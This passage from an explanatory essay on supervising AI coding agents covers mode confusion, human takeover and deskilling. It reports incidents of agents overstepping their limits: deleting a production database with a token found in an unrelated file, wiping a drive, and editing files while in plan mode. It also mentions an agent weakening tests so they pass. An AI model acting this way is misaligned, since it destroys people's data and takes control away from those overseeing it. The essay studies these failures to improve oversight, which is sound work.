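The pilots described an aborted takeoff but didn't perform one, and some might have reacted in time to the levers creeping forward. The scenario also focused on rare events, and fewer than six pilots had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route. The results are therefore not error rates for ordinary flying, but they suggest that someone can operate a system competently for a thousand hours with a wrong idea of what one of its modes does. Some pilots were surprised by the gaps in their knowledge, and one said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Experience made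 a major difference on only three tasks, and the aborted takeoff wasn't one of them.

Pilots also miss mode changes that the display announces. *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) cites Boeing research in which pilots missed 30 to 40% of mode changes, although a green box briefly highlighted each one. In a 1995 simulator experiment, researchers triggered mode changes that the pilots hadn't commanded. The display announced each change normally, but 11 of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from the intended flight path.

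### Noticing that something has stopped

Later in the simulated flight, at about 3,000 feet, Sarter and Woods cut off the glideslope, the radio signal that guides the descent to the runway. The glideslope indication and the guidance bars vanished from the pilots' main display, but no warning appeared there. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking straight at the display. The researchers didn't measure the delays precisely, but they concluded that "cueing by absence" may be a poor way to tell people that something is wrong.

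A coding agent often signals greater autonomy in the same way. After a switch from Manual to auto mode, most permission prompts stop appearing. Their absence may be even harder to notice than a missing cockpit indication, because the prompts were a nuisance and few people wonder why a nuisance has ended. A lack of prompts is also ambiguous, because even in Manual mode the agent can read files without asking and run commands that an old allow-rule covers.

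A developer who wrongly believes that auto mode is on may return from lunch to find a prompt still waiting. This wastes an hour, but the agent hasn't changed anything. The opposite mistake is much harder to discover, because a developer who wrongly believes that Manual mode is on may find out only from a changed file. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, report that pilots also usually discover a misunderstanding when the aircraft does something unexpected, such as flying through the altitude at which it should have levelled off, rather than from the displays.

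The comparison isn't exact, because Claude Code also displays its mode. In the terminal, a status bar shows "manual mode on" or "auto mode on". But the developer has to look at it, and some modes share a symbol. Manual and plan mode both have a pause symbol, and auto mode and the bypass both have a double arrow.

### Six modes and one key

Claude Code has two other modes. *Accept edits* lets the agent change files in the project and run common file commands there, including ones that move or delete files, without a permission prompt. *Don't ask* refuses any action that would normally need a prompt. Its name is easy to misread because choosing "don't ask again" at a permission prompt allows a command to run, while "don't ask" mode blocks commands that nobody has approved in advance.

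In the terminal, Shift+Tab moves from one mode to the next. At first, Anthropic left auto mode out of this cycle unless a developer had enabled it. It now appears there whenever it is available, and many sessions start in it. The same number of key presses can therefore lead somewhere new:

| Presses of Shift+Tab | Session that starts in Manual | Session that starts in auto |
|---|---|---|
| None | Manual | Auto |
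| One | Accept edits | Manual |
| Two | Plan | Accept edits |
| Three | Auto, if available; otherwise Manual | Plan |

A developer who used to press Shift+Tab once to switch from plan mode to Manual may now land in auto mode, and Anthropic notes that no confirmation appears. If the session also has bypass mode enabled, Shift+Tab goes through that mode before reaching auto. When a finished plan is waiting for approval, Shift+Tab approves it, so a developer who wants to leave plan mode without approving the plan has to press Esc first.

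People can also select a mode by accident. Rosenkrans recounts a 2007 report in which a DC-9's first officer knocked the autopilot into climb mode while cleaning the controls with a wet wipe. The crew didn't immediately notice the slow climb.

Typing a request doesn't change Claude Code's mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. If a developer writes "switch to plan mode", the model may act as though it had switched, but the permission settings stay the same.

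Auto mode suspends the broadest allow-rules, such as `python *`, but Anthropic says the settings file doesn't change. A developer who opens the file during an auto session will therefore see a rule that isn't in force. To predict what the agent will do without asking, the developer needs to know both the rules and which ones the mode suspends.

The closest parallel to an aircraft changing its own mode occurs when Claude Code's classifier repeatedly blocks actions. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code pauses auto mode and starts prompting the user. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. Suppose the classifier blocks three attempts to upload a file, and the developer then approves the next attempt when prompted. The developer may reasonably conclude that the agent is back in Manual and will ask before its next command. It won't, because approving the upload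 also restarted automated review.

A permission prompt doesn't prove that Manual mode is on, either. Auto mode still prompts the user before actions that match an "ask" rule the user has written, and usually the first time the agent tries to read a file outside the project.

### A question that becomes an edit

This mode error is invented, but each step follows from how Claude Code's modes work. A developer normally opens a session in Manual, presses Shift+Tab twice to reach plan mode, and explores an idea before changing anything. One day the session starts in auto mode because Anthropic changed the default. The developer presses Shift+Tab twice without looking at the status bar and lands in accept edits instead of plan mode.

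1. The developer types, "What would auth.ts look like without the old login library? Try the simplest version." In plan mode, this would be a request for a proposal.
2. The agent reads a dozen files without asking, exactly as it would in plan mode.
3. It rewrites auth.ts, edits three other files and deletes a helper file that nothing uses any more. Accept edits allows all of this without a prompt.
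4. It runs the tests. This would normally need approval, but the developer saved an allow-rule for `npm test *` last month.
5. It reports that it has removed the library and that all the tests pass.

The developer expected a quiet period of research, so the lack of prompts seemed normal. The status bar showed "accept edits on" throughout, but the first clear sign of the mistake was the final message. Undoing the changes would take a minute if the developer had committed everything beforehand, but it could take much longer if auth.ts also contained the developer's own unfinished work, because the two sets of edits would have to be separated.

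The wording of the request matters too. "Accept edits" mode permits changes but doesn't require them, so the agent could have answered with an explanation. But the request to "try the simplest version" made an edit a reasonable response.

Woods and Sarter find that automation surprises are most likely when a system acts without an instruction just beforehand, its user misunderstands how it works, and the system gives weak feedback about what it is doing. All three conditions were present here. The agent chose its own steps after the first message, the developer was wrong about what two key presses did, and nothing interrupted the work.

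A similar surprise can happen even when the developer has read the mode correctly. Rosenkrans quotes a definition of mode confusion that also covers crews who know which mode is on but don't fully understand how it behaves. Claude Code's plan mode can cause this kind of confusion. It normally blocks edits until the user approves the plan, but not in interactive terminal sessions where the bypass is available. There, the model is instructed to plan without editing, but any edit it attempts still goes through. Ronacher (2025), a programmer who examined plan mode, found it working in a similar way in December 2025. The model received recurring reminders that it was in read-only mode, but its tools for writing files remained available.

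Sometimes the software is at fault. In *Cursor edited a file while in plan mode*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a member of the company's team acknowledged that the agent could occasionally make edits when it was supposed to be planning. The suggested workaround was to start a new chat, because the restriction was more reliable early in a session. A reply in *Plan mode triggers code changes*, another thread on the forum, reported the same problem across different models. These users knew which mode they were in, and the agent failed to stay within it, so they hadn't made a mode error.

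### Developers are not pilots

If airline pilots misunderstand their modes after training on the automation and qualifying on each type of aircraft, developers could easily do worse, since they can install a coding agent and start using it the same afternoon. Wang and colleagues note that earlier research on occasional supervision studied trained operators of automation with fixed functions, whereas today's agents take open-ended tasks from ordinary users. But the pilots had a harder system to learn, since a typical airliner has about 25 modes for thrust, direction and altitude.

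A bigger difference is that the automatic throttle does the same thing every time in a given mode and situation, so a pilot can learn to predict it. A coding agent's mode determines which actions it can take without asking, but not which ones it will choose. A developer can know that "accept edits" is on and still not know whether a question will produce an explanation or four changed files.

Developers usually have more time than the crew at Bangalore, and many can restore an earlier version of their code. But these advantages don't help with every action. Wang and colleagues include a case in which a Cursor agent deleted a live database and its backups in roughly nine seconds. A developer may also leave an agent unwatched for an hour, which a flight crew wouldn't do during an approach.

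No published experiment appears to have directly tested how often developers mistake a coding agent's mode. Studies of pilots give good reason to expect such errors, but they don't show how often developers would make them. A similar study of developers would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could pause people during real work, ask which mode is on, and have them predict whether the next command will trigger a prompt.

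The closest evidence is about how well people understand their agents in general. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73% of practitioners said they fully understood their agent's behaviour, yet 63% of the same group had doubts about what agents claimed to be doing. Almost half of the people they interviewed described their understanding as partial or absent, and some were unsure how tools like Claude Code decide when to ask permission. Eight of the 115 survey respondents had never noticed an agent asking for permission. They may have used settings that rarely trigger permission prompts, or forgotten the prompts.

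One participant in *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) was alarmed to realise partway through a coding session that the agent could run scripts on his computer. He had misunderstood what the agent could do, which is a more basic mistake than confusing two modes. Of their 695 incidents, Wang and colleagues found 38 in which people couldn't tell what an agent was doing, had done or would do next. They didn't count mode errors separately, and publicly reported incidents are weak evidence of how often something happens.

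The most direct remedy Sarter and Woods propose is fewer, simpler modes. They also acknowledge the pressure to add modes, since different customers want different things from the same system. Developers also differ in what they want. When Wu and colleagues asked developers about giving agents more autonomy, 34% of the responses called for firmer boundaries, such as adjustable supervision and approval checkpoints. Each new level of supervision may suit someone's work, but it also adds a mode to keep track of.

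## What happens when a person has to take over?

Suppose the agent updating the login library gets stuck after 14 of its 20 actions. The tests still fail after three attempted repairs, so the agent asks the developer to finish the job. The developer has spent the last half hour answering email and now has to find out which files changed and what the three repairs were. Someone who had done the work alone would already know this.

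A *takeover* is a person's resumption of control from an automated system. It depends on *situation awareness*, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Dominates*, call these parts perception, comprehension and projection, following the human factors researcher Mica Endsley. In the stuck update, they might be:

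- **what is happening:** auth.ts and eleven other files now use the new library, and two tests fail;
- **what it means:** part of the website still expects logins in the old format;
- **what happens next:** if a colleague deploys the project now, some customers won't be able to log in.

The developer can get the first part in seconds from a list of changed files. The other two take longer, and the list doesn't help much with them.

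### Out of the loop

People who take over a task after supervising automation often perform it worse than people who were already doing it themselves. Researchers call this the *out-of-the-loop performance problem*. Endsley and Kiris studied it in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation* (1995), using a navigation task and an expert system, a program that gives advice in a narrow field. After the expert system failed, lower situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept while the system was working.

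This may happen because people watch less closely, receive different feedback or lose some of their skill. Endsley and Kiris concluded that a shift from active to passive processing most likely caused the lower awareness in their experiment. To choose a repair for a failing test, a developer has to think about why the test fails. Reading the agent's repair takes much less thought, so even a developer who watches every step may understand the problem less well than one who solved it.

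Slides by SA Technologies, Endsley's company, divide the problem into detecting a failure and working out what state the system is in. When the agent asks for help, it has already detected the failure. If it instead weakens the tests so that they pass, the developer has to do both.

### What 18 experiments found

The 18 experiments in Onnasch and colleagues' 2014 review came from fields such as aviation and process control, and each compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated, ranked them again by how well people did, and calculated the rank correlation between the two. A correlation of 1 means the rankings agree completely, 0 means they have no relationship, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

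| Result | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | .509 | Usually better |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −.337 | Somewhat worse |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | Somewhat lower |

If there were no ties, a correlation of .509 would mean that, of two conditions from the same experiment, the more automated one did better about 75% of the time while everything worked. After a failure, it would do worse about 67% of the time, and awareness would be lower about 65% of the time. With no relationship, each figure would be 50%. But many conditions did tie, because the researchers treated two conditions as equal unless the difference between them was statistically significant. The correlations also don't measure how serious the harm was, which could be a second's delay or a crash.

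Researchers call this pattern the *lumberjack effect*, because a taller tree falls harder. The evidence is most mixed for awareness, which fell with more automation in five experiments, did not clearly change in four, and rose in two, including one reported in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999).

The harm seemed to begin when automation helped people select an action as well as analyse information. In the six experiments that compared these two levels of automation, the correlation between more automation and performance after a failure was −.90, close to a perfect negative correlation. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people understand a situation better when they have to choose the action themselves.

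This point comes before the AI carries out any action. A chat assistant passes it when it recommends a repair for auth.ts, even if it can't edit the file. Restricting an AI to suggestions would therefore protect the developer's files, but not necessarily the developer's ability to take over. To preserve that ability, a developer could ask the AI what is causing the failure, then decide on a repair before looking at the AI's suggestion.

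The −.90 is less solid than it looks because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, and Onnasch and her co-author Dietrich Manzey had worked on both. The researchers also found the pattern by searching the data afterwards for possible explanations. The idea is plausible and fits what Endsley and Kiris found about passive processing, but two experiments can't establish exactly where the danger begins.

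The review also found no safe middle level of automation. Each increase seemed to add some risk after a failure, along with real benefits the rest of the time.

### Do experts have the same problem?

Most of the 18 experiments used students, so trained professionals might do better. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested this with licensed crews, who carried out realistic procedures with different degrees of automation in a full nuclear control-room simulator. The crews' situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of the lumberjack effect, and the expected effects on workload and failure handling did not appear.

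In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues objected mainly that the automation in the experiment hadn't failed. Three of the reply's four authors had also written the 2014 review. The automation was a computer system that helped crews run test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system. In the failure scenario, a valve didn't close, but the computer system kept working. The lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation itself, and a working assistant could easily help a crew deal with a broken valve.

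They also objected to the measure of awareness, which tested whether operators knew which readings were important. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The experiment didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't show a trade-off between routine performance and performance when something goes wrong. With eight crews in each condition, it may also have been too small to detect a difference. Operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because the crews' measured performance didn't get worse.

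Jamieson and Skraaning have shown that more automation doesn't always leave experts less able to deal with trouble. But Wickens and colleagues rightly note that the crews in the experiment didn't have to take over from automation that had gone wrong, and accept that the question remains open for complex work. In software, if a server runs out of disk space while an agent is working properly, the developer is in much the same position as the nuclear crews and may be glad of the help. If the agent has misdiagnosed a fault and is deleting the wrong files, the student experiments are a closer match, although their participants had far less experience than many developers.

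### How quickly drivers take over

Driving researchers have measured how long people need to take over from automation. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in simulators. They measured the time from an alert or a critical event until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

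The slowest group had a 60-second countdown, so its members may have just used the time available. In general, drivers with more time took 1.35 seconds longer to take over than drivers with less. Holding a phone or other device added 1.33 seconds. Drivers' second takeover in the same experiment was one second faster than their first.

Two reviews suggest that an alert from the car shortens takeovers. One gives an average reduction of 0.58 seconds, while *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, gives a much larger reduction of 64.7%.

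In Zhang and colleagues' data, 93% of the average takeover times came from conditions in which the car told the driver to take over. The driving figures therefore mostly leave out the time a person would need to notice an unannounced failure. Coding agents often give no alert. An agent that has misunderstood its task may continue without signaling a problem, so the developer has to discover it alone.

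Takeover times may also leave out much of the time needed to understand the situation, since a driver can brake before knowing what is ahead. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that the review measured how fast drivers took over, not how well. They add that averages hide slower drivers, who are more likely to crash.

How well a takeover goes depends on the situation as well as the person's readiness. In Azimi and colleagues' simulator experiment, the type of hazard affected takeovers more than whether drivers were also doing another task. Pedestrians led to longer and more variable manoeuvres than a crash scene. Similarly, an alert developer will find it much easier to take over a half-written function than a half-finished change to a live database.

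### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted PocketOS's live database, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, had a task in a staging environment, a separate setup for testing.

Crane, the company's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent ran into a problem with login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent a single request to Railway, the cloud company that hosted the data. Railway's system didn't require confirmation. The database and the backups stored with it disappeared in nine seconds.

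PocketOS had created that token to manage web addresses, and Crane hadn't known it could also delete data. Crane says Railway offered no way to limit what its tokens could do. In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed but acknowledges that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious.

It is unclear whether anybody was watching the agent. ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* reports that Crane was monitoring it and could do nothing, but Crane's own post doesn't mention this. Comparing an average driver's 2.72 seconds with the nine seconds here is misleading, because the agent deleted everything with one request and a person would have had to stop it before it sent that request.

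The better opportunity came earlier, when the agent searched for a token in a file unrelated to its task. A developer who was watching might have found this odd enough to intervene. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for treating early mistakes as warnings. In two collections of agent records, taking earlier errors into account improved predictions of later ones. The evidence is preliminary, since the test on coding sessions included only 52 errors, but it suggests that a person should consider taking over before anything serious has happened.

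Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data, and PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup. By then it was Saturday, and people were arriving to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those companies reconstruct the bookings from payments, calendars and emails.

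Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, from backups it kept elsewhere, according to Tom's Hardware, but the deletion had still disrupted Saturday's business.

### When a takeover can still help

Driving researchers compare the takeover time with a *time budget*, the time left before the car hits something or reaches the limit of its automation. A similar comparison works for software, but noticing and understanding need to be counted separately because there may be no alert.

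A person can't stop a harmful action without first noticing it, and usually has to understand it to know what to stop. These times add up. Meanwhile, the action is heading towards the point at which nobody can undo its effects. Counting from the start of the harmful action, a takeover can prevent lasting harm only if:

**time to notice + time to understand + time to stop < time to irreversible harm**

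Sometimes a person can stop an agent before understanding what it is doing. Pausing an agent that is editing text files does almost no harm. Interrupting a half-finished database change is riskier, so the person needs to understand more before acting. An early warning, such as the agent's search for a token, gives the person more time to do that.

The first two examples below are invented. The other two use Crane's ten minutes as a rough estimate of how long a takeover would have taken.

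| Situation | Time to notice, understand and stop | Time to irreversible harm | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bad edit to auth.ts that goes live tomorrow | 3 hours | 24 hours | Yes |
| The same edit, if it goes live automatically and exposes customer data | 3 hours | 10 minutes | No |
| The PocketOS deletion, if no other backup had existed | 10 minutes | 9 seconds | No |
| The same deletion with a 48-hour delay | 10 minutes | 48 hours | Yes |

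Much of an agent's work resembles the first example. If the developer saved the earlier version of the code in the project's history, nobody has to catch a bad edit within seconds. The developer can read the changes hours later and reverse them. Watching every step wastes time if nothing else depends on the changes yet.

When the agent deleted the PocketOS volume, Railway already gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion made through the website's dashboard. The API, which programs use to send commands directly, deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the delay there too. This gives a person 48 hours to step in instead of nine seconds, and no amount of training or attention could make up that difference.

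A delay helps only if it covers the route the agent takes. Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, another customer lost a volume through the API. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's forum, an employee explained that the deletion was permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. After the PocketOS recovery, a customer who had deleted data with a command inside a database asked for the same help in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. The reply was that these were "two very different scenarios", because Railway's safeguards covered the deletion of a whole volume. The result may look the same to the customer in every case, but depending on how the data was deleted, there can be two days to undo it or no time at all.

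Average times can also be falsely reassuring. Suppose developers need six minutes on average to take over, and the harm becomes permanent after ten. If one developer in five needs more than ten minutes, one takeover in five will come too late, even though the average is within the limit. A team should therefore compare its slower takeover times with how quickly the faster failures cause permanent harm.

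### How takeovers fail in practice

In many of the 695 incidents collected by Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, something went wrong and people couldn't fix it. The researchers distinguish four ways this happens. They also separate "high autonomy" incidents, in which the AI took the lead, from those in which a person took part in each of the AI's contributions.

| Problem | What happens | Incidents | High autonomy |
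|---|---|---|---|
| Undetected failure | Nobody notices the error before it affects later work or other people | 152 | 38 |
| No time to intervene | The problem is visible, but nobody has a real chance to stop it before it takes effect | 60 | 54 |
| Failed handoff | Somebody tries to stop the system or take over, but doesn't regain control | 42 | 17 |
| No effective repair | The people affected can't undo the action or get it put right | 42 | 20 |

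An incident can appear in more than one row, so the rows don't add up to the number of incidents. The counts also don't measure how common each problem is, because Wang and colleagues took their incidents from two public databases. A successful takeover is unlikely to appear there because it leaves little to report, and a failure can't appear until somebody detects it.

The 54 out of 60 fits the idea that agents acting alone leave people less time to respond. However, the high-autonomy incidents are mostly recent and involve different products, and the researchers draw no conclusions from differences between the counts.

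A person can't take over in time if a failure goes unnoticed. Lovable, an AI app builder, produced a backwards login check that blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. More than 170 apps went live with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records. A faster way to stop the agent wouldn't have helped, because nobody knew about the flaw.

Even a person paying perfect attention may be unable to stop an agent when there is no time to intervene. Wang and colleagues count the PocketOS deletion among these cases, along with one in which an agent at a financial firm exported 45,000 customer records in response to a deceptive request. The firm's log recorded the export only after the data had left.

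In a failed handoff, somebody has noticed the problem but can't stop it, as happened with Summer Yue's inbox. In an older case, an Australian telecommunications company's software repeatedly sent technicians out by mistake while staff tried to stop it. Each visit added to the cost, and stopping the software couldn't recover the time technicians had already spent.

The last problem is that a person may take over too late to undo the damage. A user of Google's Antigravity agent wanted to clear one project's temporary files, but the agent deleted everything on a section of the drive. Its command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. In another incident, an agent testing what it could do with a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list. When asked to undo this, it reported that it couldn't restore the member's place. The member had never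 used the agent and had no way to take over from it.

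## Does supervising agents weaken the skills it depends on?

Suppose the developer who takes over the stuck login update used to debug such problems by hand, but agents have done nearly all the debugging for the past two years. The developer still has the same job title and permissions, but may no longer be able to do the work. That would be a problem even if no takeover were needed, because reviewing an agent's repair requires much of the same knowledge as writing one.

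### Bainbridge's argument

This worry is much older than coding agents. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about industrial plants and aircraft, and argued that automation can make the remaining human work harder:

1. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate. The operator keeps whatever is left.
2. The operator now spends most of the time watching the system, and takes over when something goes wrong.
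3. Watching gives little practice. Physical skills deteriorate with disuse, and people find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom use.
4. A takeover usually means that the plant is behaving abnormally, so the operator needs more skill than usual and has had less practice.
5. The most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may therefore need the most operator training.

An operator who is out of practice also has trouble interpreting how the plant responds to an adjustment. A bad response could come from a fault in the plant or from a clumsy adjustment. A developer whose repair fails has the same problem, since either the diagnosis or the new code could be wrong.

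Monitoring is no easier. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour. The company also installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, yet expects the operator to judge whether those decisions are right. (Some operators avoided the whole problem. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.)

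The argument covers three different effects, which people often call "deskilling" without distinguishing them:

- **Skill degradation:** a developer who could once debug well gets worse through lack of practice.
- **Never acquiring the skill:** a developer who started out with agents never learns to debug. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of 1983 were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations wouldn't have.
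- **Unfamiliarity:** a developer can debug perfectly well but doesn't know this particular code. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

A competent developer might get to know a small project in an afternoon, but someone who never learned to debug could need years.

### Do experienced people lose their skills?

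Pilots have worked with automation for decades. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator with various parts of the automation switched off.

The pilots' ability to read the instruments and handle the controls was mostly intact, though few of them practised flying without any automatic guidance. Their navigation was much worse. All 16 had learned to navigate by radio beacon, but none still practised it, and only one completed the arrival, approach and aborted landing without a significant error. They lost track of where they were and what they had to do next, although nearly all of them still remembered how to tune the radio.

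The pilots also had trouble diagnosing faults. When the researchers made an altimeter give false readings, every pilot noticed something was wrong, but five didn't check the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude.

This result is discouraging for developers because debugging is more like navigation and diagnosis than handling the controls. But the researchers had no earlier scores for these pilots, so they can't show how much skill each one had lost. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that staying engaged with the automation may preserve the skill, though distracted pilots may simply have flown worse during the test.

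*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. The AI was on or off depending on the date, and the study compared only colonoscopies done without it, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

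The decline remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists several published objections, including that the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking. Detection of advanced adenomas didn't fall. The doctors may also have been busier, since the data include 795 colonoscopies from before the change and 1,382 from after it, including those done with AI.

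A newer trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before the AI period and 27.2% after it, a difference that could be due to chance.

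The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the final phase, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may therefore be temporary. A doctor used to seeing markers might search less carefully on a day without them but still have the skill. Removing the AI may instead have made little difference to the experienced Norwegians, because it hadn't improved their detection and they may have paid it little attention.

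### Do beginners still learn?

Developers used to learn a good deal just by solving problems. *Agents That Teach* (2026) describes how they would search for an answer, read explanations, compare alternatives and write a fix they could justify. An agent can do all of this for them.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how AI assistance affects learning. They gave 52 mostly junior software engineers 35 minutes to build two features with Trio, a Python library that was new to them. A randomly chosen group had access to an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

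The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who coded by hand. The gap was widest on debugging questions. According to Anthropic, where the study was done, people without AI ran into more errors and probably got better at debugging by resolving them. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

Because the trial assigned participants to groups at random, it is good evidence that AI assistance can hinder learning. However, participants took the quiz right after the task, so it's unknown whether the gap would last. The trial also tested a chat assistant in a sidebar, not an agent, which would presumably leave the learner even less to do.

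Evidence over longer periods is weaker. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records showed more signs of AI use generally improved more slowly, but this wasn't true of those on the rosters of two elite competitions. The best programmers may use AI to practise harder, or they may improve whatever they do.

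AI doesn't always hurt beginners. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), doctors who had trained with AI did better in their later independent work than doctors who had trained without it, though the study had only six doctors.

Some people may never acquire the skill because nobody hires them. *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites US payroll data showing that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 20% between late 2022 and September 2025. The decline began around the launch of ChatGPT, but that timing doesn't prove that AI caused it. Whatever the cause, a company that hires no junior developers now will have trouble finding senior ones in ten years.

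### Do people know the code an agent wrote for them?

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web game similar to tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent that edited their files. The other half used a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Afterwards, the students answered 12 questions about their own code without access to the full files.

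The agent users had built better games in less time, but they understood their code much less well, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. All the students then had to add features with only the chatbot to help. The agent users did slightly better, apparently because they started from better code. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the starting code, the agent users did worse.

The seven students who reviewed and accepted the agent's edits file by file averaged 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for the six who let changes through automatically. But the students who reviewed the edits had known more to begin with, and they still scored below the chatbot group's average.

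The students had little reason to study the code, since nobody had told them that questions would follow and they were never going to maintain the game. A professional responsible for a live website has more reason to study it. The agent also ran on GPT-4.1, which is now an old model. A newer one might write clearer code, or it might write so much more code that people read even less of it.

A developer can learn unfamiliar code by reading it, as long as there isn't too much of it. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) discusses *cognitive debt*, the shortfall in understanding that builds up when a project gains code faster than its developers can take it in. After months of this, the developer taking over the login update could need weeks to read the code and may have only an hour.

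### What about professional developers?

Studies that follow professionals over time mostly show that their work has changed. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed 95 software engineers in October 2024 and again six months later, and 82% of participants felt that they spent less time writing code. Directing an AI, evaluating its output and correcting its mistakes replace that time, and Vella and Blincoe propose calling this "supervisory engineering work". Sergeyuk, Serova and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with AI*, analysed two years of activity logs from 800 developers and found that AI users wrote much more code and deleted much more.

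These results support the part of Bainbridge's argument about lost practice, but they don't measure ability. Surveys about skill don't measure it either. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64% of practitioners named skill degradation as a risk, and one interviewee said "my level of human thinking has dropped a lot". The interviewee may be right, but developers can be badly wrong about how AI affects their own work. In a 2025 trial by Becker and colleagues, experienced developers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

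None of these studies repeatedly tested professionals' unaided skills over months of work with agents. In July 2026, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* similarly described the evidence for deskilling in software as consisting of industry logs and self-reports.

### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, saying that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their view, people need attention, judgement and expertise to supervise an agent, and prolonged use of agents weakens all three.

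They also describe a possible feedback loop. Suppose a tired reviewer approves whatever comes with a short, confident summary. If the company treats approvals as a sign of success when it trains the next model, that model will produce more short, confident summaries. Reviewers will then have less reason to look closely, and their approvals will become a worse guide for training.

The evidence for each link varies a great deal:

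| Link in the argument | Evidence from AI coding tools | Evidence from other fields |
|---|---|---|
| People do less of the work themselves | Surveys and logs of professionals | Pilots rarely practise some manual skills |
| They know the work less well | An experiment with students using an agent | Experiments on taking over from automation |
| They lose skills they had | Self-report only | Pilots' navigation; conflicting results from colonoscopy |
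| Beginners don't acquire the skills | A randomised trial with a chat assistant | Mixed results |
| Weaker skills lead to worse oversight | No direct test | Little direct evidence |
| Careless approvals make later models harder to oversee | No direct test | A hypothesis |

The most important gap in the evidence is the link between skills and oversight. There is good evidence that people approve agents' actions carelessly, but not that they do so because their skills have faded. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, for example, testers' refusal rate dropped within a single session. Programming skills don't fade that quickly, so fatigue or haste is a much better explanation.

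The slogan is also misleading about the cause. Bainbridge argues that skills fade because people stop practising, and supervision is what they do instead. A developer who supervises agents in the morning and debugs by hand in the afternoon is still practising. Mitchell and colleagues seem to accept this, since they recommend regular work without AI.

### Three replies

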